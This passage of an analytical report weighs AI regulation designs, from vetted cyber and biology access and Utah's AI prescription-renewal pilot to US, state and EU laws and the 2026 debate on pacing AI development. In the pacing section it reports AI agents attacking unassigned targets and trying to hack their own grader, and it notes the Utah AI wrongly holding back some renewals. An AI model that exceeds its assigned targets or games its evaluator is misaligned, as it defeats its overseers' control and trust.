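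People still had to check and repair flaws, which now took longer than finding them. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives eight months as the usual lag of downloadable models. If maintainers can repair 1,000 flaws a month, that head start lets them deal with 8,000 of the 10,000. Letting more people search would only lengthen the list. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to pay for repair tools and for engineers who can install them. Many hospitals and water companies don't have the staff to use a model like Mythos even if someone gives it to them.

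Ee and Kraprayoon also warn that restricted access can delay lifesaving innovations, and that outsiders can't easily check a company's claims about a model they can't use. In this case the general delay was short, as Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, about two months after Glasswing began. Biologists had to wait longer for its full abilities.

### Organizations left out

Most of the first Glasswing partners were large American firms. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most of the world's governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their security. FinDev Gateway (2026), a website on financial services for poor people, points out that many small lenders and mobile-money operators in developing countries can't afford to build equivalent defenses. A small Kenyan lender that runs the same operating system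 as JPMorganChase may benefit from the same repairs, but it gets no help with flaws in its own software.

AI companies now have a large say in who gets protected, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes. These companies know their models better than any official, but they may favor customers who pay well, and applicants they reject have no obvious place to appeal.

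Access became much wider in October, when Anthropic introduced the three levels described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. An independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can apply for the lowest level, and the company aims to answer within two days. Firms that attack clients' systems with permission have to provide more evidence. A firm without an industry listing or accreditation must be at least a year old and employ two certified testers. For tests of power grids and the systems that move money between banks, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government and does not promise a decision by a set date. A foreign power company may not want to tell the US government about its weak points.

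These checks make it harder for attackers to pose as a security firm, as a suspected Chinese group did in 2025. A spy could still steal a real firm's account, so the program also sets rules for how users log in. Some legitimate users still get blocked by mistake.

### Vetted access for biologists

Companies have moved more slowly in biology. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said the company was working with the US government on access to its Mythos-class models for vetted researchers, whose work Fable's filters blocked. OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions under contract, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, applicants must prove who they are and which organization they belong to, and their research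 must fit its mission.

A virologist at a large university can meet these conditions, but a retired scientist, a two-person company or a small laboratory in a poor country may not, even if their work is just as useful and no more dangerous.

*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes having research institutions vouch for their own scientists, much as banks check their customers. It argues that filters are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a newly designed protein will do. Companies would still compare designs with known sequences and watch for suspicious behavior. A national health institute could vouch for small laboratories that have no contract with an AI company.

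Vetting does not stop a trusted person who turns to crime. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. A university held responsible for its scientists might also refuse to vouch for anyone it didn't know well.

### Updates approved in advance

Medical software presents a different problem, because a rule meant to stop bad products can also delay repairs to good ones. A maker ordinarily needs a new FDA clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, the agency reviews the change before the maker has finished it:

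1. When the maker applies to sell the software, it lists the changes it expects to make, such as retraining a nodule detector on images from a new brand of scanner.
2. It explains how it will make and test each change, including the data it will use and the score the new version must reach.
3. It assesses the risks of each change and how the tests would reveal them.
4. The FDA reviews this plan together with the software.
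5. After clearance, the maker can release an update that follows the plan and passes the tests, without applying again. An update that fails stays off the market.
6. If the maker wants a change outside the plan, such as detecting fractures as well, it may need a new clearance.

In an early example from February 2020, the FDA authorized software that guides medical staff in taking ultrasound images of the heart, together with such a plan.

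People who disagree about much else support these plans. In the RealClearHealth opinion article *The War on Medical AI Is Raising Your Healthcare Bill*, a policy analyst who opposes compulsory human review of every AI result argues that the plans should become the norm. RSNA, which opposed the exemption for scan readers, wanted them to be compulsory. Their agreement is good evidence against premise 4 as it applies to medical software, though neither has measured how much time the plans save.

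The plans depend on the maker's foresight and its own tests. If nobody thought to include images of older patients in the tests, an update could pass even though it works less well for them. The plans also do nothing about misuse.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah waived some of its rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could test an AI that renews prescriptions. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a patient confirms their identity and answers the chatbot's questions about their health, and the chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. The system covers about 190 common drugs, but no controlled substances or injections.

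The pilot has three phases. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, a doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it goes. In the third phase, doctors check only a random sample. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check 10% of cases in the second phase, which would make that phase a much weaker test.

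Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called on April 20 for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which had learned of the pilot only after its launch, argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect, and that patients who skip that review may stay on outdated treatment for years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State officials refused the next day on the grounds that a doctor was still checking every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

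That is a good answer for the first phase, but the board also worried about what would follow. As long as a doctor checks everything, the pilot can't save doctors much work. Tanner reports that it was still in the first phase in November. Its original term was 12 months, so unless Utah extends it, the test may end before the AI has renewed any prescriptions on its own.

The early results give a rough count of the two errors a regulator can make, wrongly allowing and wrongly blocking. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72. The first doctor to review these wanted more information in six or seven cases, and in about two of those a second doctor didn't approve the renewal either. The AI held back the other 28 requests, and doctors thought it was too cautious in up to nine of them. So it seems to have wrongly blocked renewals more often than it wrongly allowed them. But the doctors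 worked for Doctronic and judged each case on what the AI had gathered, so a blood test missing from the file could mislead both the AI and the doctors.

Small pilots also can't rule out rare harm. Utah had heard of no serious incidents by spring, according to its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Even if none of the first 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2% (3/250). After 1,250 patients without serious harm, the upper limit would be 0.24%, or about one patient in 400.

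Critics wanted Doctronic to see patients' full medical records, because the pharmacy database doesn't show kidney tests or a hospital's advice to stop a drug. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered refusing prescription renewals unless the patient supplied records or accepted a free remote appointment. They rejected this partly because 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead, they recommended that Doctronic offer patients both options and record why they decline. The stricter rule might have denied renewals to fewer people than the 22% suggests, since patients without a primary care provider could still have taken the free appointment.

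The benefit is also uncertain. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, which includes not being able to afford the drug. An AI that renews prescriptions can help only some of these people. Utah could measure how many by offering the service by lottery and comparing the doses missed by people who were offered it and people who weren't.

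The state responded to criticism by beginning an independent evaluation, removing a drug from the list and setting up a working group with the board. Federal regulators may still object, but Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. Undated slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* mention about 40 proposals for new pilots, so the quality of supervision will soon matter to many more patients.

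### Liability after harm

Utah also relied on liability to make Doctronic pay for any injuries. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) preserved patients' right to sue. But in its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If the AI had renewed a blood thinner for a patient who was already bleeding, the patient might have recovered only $200 of a $40,000 hospital bill.

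State officials proposed to remove the malpractice waiver and lift the limit for renewals. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). An injured patient should therefore be able to collect compensation, and the insurer has a reason to care whether the AI asks about bleeding. Liability works well in this case because the patient would probably know who renewed the prescription.

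It works less well when victims can't find the culprit or the culprit can't pay. A company's expected payment is roughly

chance that victims identify it and win × the smaller of the harm and what it can pay.

Suppose a company's AI could cause $100 million of damage, the company has only $20 million, and the victims have a 10% chance of winning in court. The company's expected payment is $2 million, so it would lose money by spending $3 million on a safeguard certain to prevent the damage, even though everyone else would be far better off. Compulsory insurance would help cover damages the company can't pay, but it wouldn't fix the victims' low chance of winning.

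The criminals behind a cyberattack may be abroad and unknown. A hospital they attacked could sue the developer of the model they used, but it would have to show which model it was and that another would not have worked as well. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and Gans's case for liability also assumes that harms are limited in size. Lawmakers therefore need some check on models before release to guard against the largest dangers.

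### The designs compared

| Design | Harm addressed | Benefit preserved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-track regulation | Cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control | Faster approval of drugs and other products AI helps create | Blocking a model also blocks the tools built on it |
| Rules on uses | Faults and bias in a particular product | Other uses of the same model | Criminals don't apply for clearance |
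| Rules on models | Dangerous abilities, before release | Work that smaller models can do | Miss faults that depend on how people use the model |
| Staged access for cyber defense | Attacks on flaws nobody has repaired | Early use by vetted defenders | Small and foreign organizations may wait, and repairs are slow |
| Vetted access for biologists | Help with biological weapons | Research at recognized institutions | Excludes small laboratories and trusts insiders |
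| Pre-approved updates | Faulty changes to medical software | Quick improvements | Rely on the maker's foresight and tests |
| Supervised pilots | Errors by new AI services | Early use while evidence builds | Miss rare harms, and supervision uses up the time saved |
| Liability | Injuries with a known culprit who can pay | Sale without waiting for approval | Fails for vast or untraceable harm |

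## How lawmakers and AI companies have argued the trade-off

Lawmakers have argued over one bill or order at a time and have seldom compared designs like these. Most speakers have defended only one or two of the premises their conclusions depended on.

### Cancer cures in the Senate

In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, sorted about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses into recurring themes. One theme was that AI would bring enormous benefits in health, education and the environment, which is premise 1 of the case against a rule.

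The evidence was mostly prediction. In the first hearing, Altman said OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. In the second, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that limitation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, estimated that AI able to do whatever people can would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, but did not tell the senators where the figure came from.

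Leach argues that promises like these made any present harm look worth accepting. They also drew attention away from people AI was already hurting, such as older Americans who lose money to automated scams.

The testimony supports the first half of this claim better than the second. Senators did repeat industry's hopes as if they were facts, but several of the witnesses who expected the most from AI also wanted the strictest rules. Russell had signed an open letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Altman asked Congress for a new agency to license them. Leach also chose representative quotations instead of counting how often each argument came up, and did not test whether any argument changed a senator's mind.

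Another theme was that nobody could stop AI, which would make premise 2 of the case for a rule false. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said the genie was already out of the bottle, and Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach sees a contradiction in industry describing AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that heavy rules would stall it. Both could be true if the rules stalled AI in one country while others carried on, an argument witnesses and senators often made about China.

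Christina Montgomery of IBM proposed "precision regulation" of particular uses as a lighter alternative to Altman's idea of licensing. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley preferred Altman's idea and published a plan for a licensing body in September 2023. Congress never passed it.

### California's first attempt

With Congress deadlocked, the debate moved to California, where most of the leading companies are based. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a model-based rule by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took a very large amount of computing power and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules and caused serious harm.

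The bill's supporters included Elon Musk and two of the best-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Wiener argued that the bill would delay very little because the large companies had already promised to do much of what it required. Anthropic asked for changes, including less enforcement before any harm occurs. After legislators made many of those changes, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

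OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed the bill. OpenAI said it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should set the rules on such dangers. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that companies would stop releasing their models for download if they could be liable for what other people did with them, and that this would hurt universities.

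This was a good argument about premise 2, because Li explained how a rule on a few rich companies could hurt a hospital laboratory. A laboratory that adapted a free model to read tissue samples would have been too small for the bill to apply to it, but it could still have lost the model. However, Li did not estimate how likely that was, and had an interest in the outcome, because Li's start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill.

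Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but his main objection was that the bill covered only the largest models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill would apply strict standards to basic uses of large models, at the risk of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

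The objections that the bill covered too little and that it covered too much are consistent if, as Newsom suggested, the right rule depends on how people use a model. But the bill was meant to prevent disasters such as a biological attack, and a rule on uses does little to stop someone who ignores it. Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to work out an alternative.

### Deregulation in Washington

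Donald Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, citing the costs that the EU's data protection law imposes on small firms. The studies of apps support him on that, though they probably overstate the loss. He argued that safety concerns should not come first, though he did not claim they were worthless. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

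In July 2025, the U.S. federal government's AI plan, *Winning the Race*, blamed the slow adoption of AI in health care partly on complicated regulation. It also blamed distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for managing its risks. Better rules might ease both of those problems, so even this deregulatory plan did not treat every rule as a cause of delay.

Congress came close to stopping states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said 50 sets of rules would burden small companies most and help China. Senator Ted Cruz compared the proposal to the 1998 law that kept states from taxing internet access.

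The 1998 ban on one kind of tax is a poor precedent for the moratorium. It removed a single cost, while the moratorium would have removed rules against many harms and put no federal rules in their place. To justify that, supporters needed something close to the strongest form of premise 4, that hardly any rule a state might write in ten years would do more good than harm. The objection about 50 sets of rules supports one national rule, which is a different proposal.

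Forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors objected to the moratorium. Amodei called a ten-year moratorium far too blunt. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, feared it would undermine state laws that protect children online and musicians' voices, and she abandoned a five-year compromise she had negotiated with Cruz. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

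Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In it, Trump argued that Colorado's law against biased algorithms pushed companies to make their models give false answers. The order's proposals for a national law would have exempted state rules on child safety, such as California's SB 243 on companion chatbots.

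A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended on judges, Congress and how much states feared losing the money. The White House (2026) later published a national framework for AI, but it was still a proposal in July. States kept passing their own laws, including dozens on AI in health care.

### The state laws that passed

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The new bill followed the experts' advice to begin with disclosure. It dropped the shutdown and audit requirements, and required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

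New York made a similar change within a single bill. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the trade news site The Paypers, describes its final duties. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first state law to require yearly independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

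| Law | In force | Main duties of the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

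Premise 2 of the case against regulation looks weak for these laws. California and New York don't make companies wait for approval, and their main duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York fines such a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is tiny relative to its revenue. After California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released several Claude models within the year, including Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. It might have released them faster without the law, but a large delay is hard to believe.

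Disclosure laws demand little of companies, which also limits how much they protect the public. If a company publishes a poor safety plan and follows it, such a law may do little more than let outsiders complain. Quartz reports that Amodei regards the California and New York laws as early templates but warns that careless overreach would invite a backlash and produce "safety theater".

### Europe postpones its duties

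The European Union already had a general AI law, so its dispute was about when to apply it. The AI Act's duties for most high-risk uses, such as software that grades pupils, were due to take effect in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They said unclear and overlapping rules were holding back European AI.

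The European Commission gave a more practical reason when it proposed a delay that November. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late. For example, a company that made a grading program would have been legally required to use good training data before anyone had settled what counted as good enough.

A coalition of 127 civil society groups and trade unions called the Commission's wider package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. Opponents of the delay could accept that the standards were late and still argue that the EU should finish them faster, and that the delay would leave people exposed to biased software.

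In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a compromise that delays duties for grading programs and other stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, and for AI in medical devices until August 2, 2028. It also added the ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes that took effect in December. The delayed duties mostly concern faults and bias in useful products, while the ban targets misuse and barely affects legitimate users.

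Postponing a rule can speed up the release of a product if its maker was waiting for clear instructions, but it won't speed up a medical device that is waiting for a certificate under the older device law. The delay mainly hurts people the new duties would have protected, such as a pupil whose exam is graded by a faulty program in early 2027. Companies that had already paid to comply also lose part of their advantage over those that waited.

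### The order of June 2026

The American government moved back toward oversight after Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack. In June 2026 Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It called for classified tests of AI models and a voluntary arrangement under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

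Thirty days is short compared with the months a medical device spends in review, and there may be no delay if officials test a model while the company is preparing to release it. The arrangement was voluntary at first, but on June 12 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two best models. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result was a licensing system in practice.

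Anthropic's users got the models back on July 1. Estimating what they lost would mean comparing each withdrawn model with the best one still available. Economists in effect made this kind of comparison when they studied Italian programmers who had lost ChatGPT but kept other tools. If Fable 5 saved a programmer two hours a week more than the older Opus 4.8, that programmer would have lost about five and a half hours over the 19 days without it.

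The loss to medicine from those 19 days was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was removed, so few people depended on it, and its filters sent most biology questions to the older model. The uncertainty may have done more harm, because hospitals are less likely to build services on a new model, and companies are less likely to release one, if officials might remove it without warning.

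By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing arrangement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. But officials could publish how many models they had tested, how long each test took and how many releases they had changed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't judge how much the testing delays releases or how much harm it prevents.

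### Amodei's case for slowing down

The largest dispute began on September 12, 2026, when Amodei (2026), the head of a leading AI company, asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI to advance more slowly. He also believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He therefore accepts a very strong form of premise 1 of the case against a slowdown.

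Amodei then gives two reasons for slowing down anyway. First, AI development had been speeding up since about the summer because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had told them to attack and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but he thinks that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow as models improve.

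His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

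*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes several levels of the third step. Amodei thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be even harder. He compares the speed limit to the treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each side able to deter the other. A general slowdown or pause would be the hardest to agree on.

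Amodei also says he rejected a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. Now, he says, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Bostrom's model, pausing late is also better because researchers learn most from a system they can test.

Whether the extra year is worth its cost depends on which disaster it prevents. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI's cures would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and slowing down delays the cures by one year. The delay then results in 6 million additional deaths. If the danger is that AI kills all 8 billion people, the delay saves lives on average as long as it lowers that risk by more than

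6 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.08 percentage points.

If the danger is an attack that causes $300 billion of damage and kills nobody, the delay would do far more harm than good. Even if the delay were certain to prevent the attack, it would save only $50,000 for each life lost because of it. Amodei's argument therefore depends much more on the later, larger disasters than on the one he describes in most detail.

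The 6 million figure is probably far too high for a one-year delay, because new medicines must also go through trials that better AI hardly shortens. Hospitals would also keep all the AI models they already had, so the deaths Newton warned of would come only from cures arriving late.

### Altman, Zuckerberg, Huang and Trump

Altman agreed with Amodei the next day. He wrote that safety checks and monitoring "have significant costs", but that pacing "will be well worth this cost". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought pacing would help maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Supporters of regulation also argue that AI needs public consent. Altman added that progress would still be rapid, though slower than it could be.

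Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disputed premise 4 of the case for a rule. He argued that every company already has the incentive and the ability to train its models safely, partly because it faces "significant liability" if they do harm, so a coordinated slowdown would be unnecessary (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further and said that market forces made new laws unnecessary. Huang had said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can", according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

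Companies lose business over some failures. A hospital that buys a bad scan reader can choose a different one next time, and a company whose chatbots are unreliable loses customers. But the threat of losing business is the weakest incentive where the dangers are the ones Amodei was worried about. The Hugging Face attack hurt a company that had not chosen to take part in OpenAI's test, and no company could pay for a disaster that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't, so it may want a limit on all companies even if it would never accept one by itself.

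President Trump disputed the danger. He said that "negative forces" were warning of things that "won't happen", and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He offered no evidence about the risks. His second remark is an argument about premise 3, since it implies that losing to China would be a further harm of a slowdown. If an American slowdown let China build the same dangerous system first, it would avert little harm.

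That argument is weaker if China slows down too, or if the slowdown is shorter than America's lead over China. Amodei himself wanted to keep that lead. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, told Huamani and Chan that a coordinated slowdown was possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" at present.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" and a meeting with industry leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act immediately. Neither proposed a specific rule. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026), Garekar judged that Congress was too divided to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident.

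On September 29, the government settled for promises from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which signed a one-page accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord mentions future laws only vaguely. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

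The accord commits the companies to checks without limiting their speed, so both Huang and Amodei could sign it. Patients and scientists have little reason to fear that it will cause delays. But the public has little protection if a company breaks its word, because nobody can enforce a moral obligation in court.

### The 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) again rejects stopping or pausing AI as unworkable and undesirable, because of AI's benefits and because authoritarian states might get ahead. He argues that developers can make the risk of disaster very small if they choose well, and denies that it is fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He wants a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a way to pace AI's overall progress. This goes beyond the testing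 law he proposed in June.

The most concrete part is the speed limit. A company that finishes training a significantly better model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. Anthropic promised to start with a voluntary 14-day wait. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

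This wait would hardly affect current uses of AI because it restricts only research on making AI more capable. A chemist could use the new model for drug design as soon as Anthropic released it. The wait would delay only the benefits that depend on later models.

Häggström (2026), who had attacked Bostrom's paper as reckless, thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he assumes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control, so six waits would gain humanity 84 days. He compares Amodei to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop.

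The delay may be even shorter than 84 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because a company can continue its research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

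The figures depend on a forecast of unprecedented events, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A stronger rule would also have to limit research with the older models. That would delay more of AI's later benefits along with the danger, so critics who want a longer slowdown can't assume it has no downside.

The critics disagree with Amodei partly about how fast safety research can work. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so a safe slowdown would probably need China's agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause first to show that it is serious. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will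 turn out well if everyone does their job (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. Amodei answers that a company at the front can pull its rivals toward safer habits. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, but this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a 90-day wait, because admitting evaluators hurts a company much less than falling behind does.

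### Charges of self-interest

Critics often accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve the regulated company rather than the public. Vance warned in Paris that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about the September plan, saying that a few "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

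SB 53 places its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it costs Anthropic and OpenAI more than it costs a start-up. Regulatory capture is therefore an unlikely explanation for Anthropic's support. Gomez's objection is stronger, because an agreement among the leading companies on how fast AI may advance could also protect them from competition. Governments could reduce this danger by setting the limit themselves and giving smaller companies, universities and hospitals a say. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, asked for this kind of broad representation.

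Other critics accuse companies of warning about AI while lobbying against rules. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI could say that it always wanted federal rules instead of state ones, which would explain its opposition to SB 1047 but not Altman's remark, since a license is a form of government approval.

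Both camps also spend money on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light AI regulation. It soon targeted Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

Those who oppose a slowdown have at least as much at stake. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips used to train AI and would lose sales if companies trained fewer models. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the slowdown. Its draft prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reports. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't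 show that Anthropic's managers expect a disaster or that they are exaggerating to impress investors.

A speaker's interest is a reason to check a claim against any available evidence. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the training delay, according to Parekh, though it should have fallen if pacing were expensive for the company. Investors may have thought the measures would cost little, as Häggström does, or that they made a damaging accident or a harsher law less likely. The training delay, reported in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, could be a real sacrifice, but outsiders can't tell whether the company would otherwise have been ready to begin in November.
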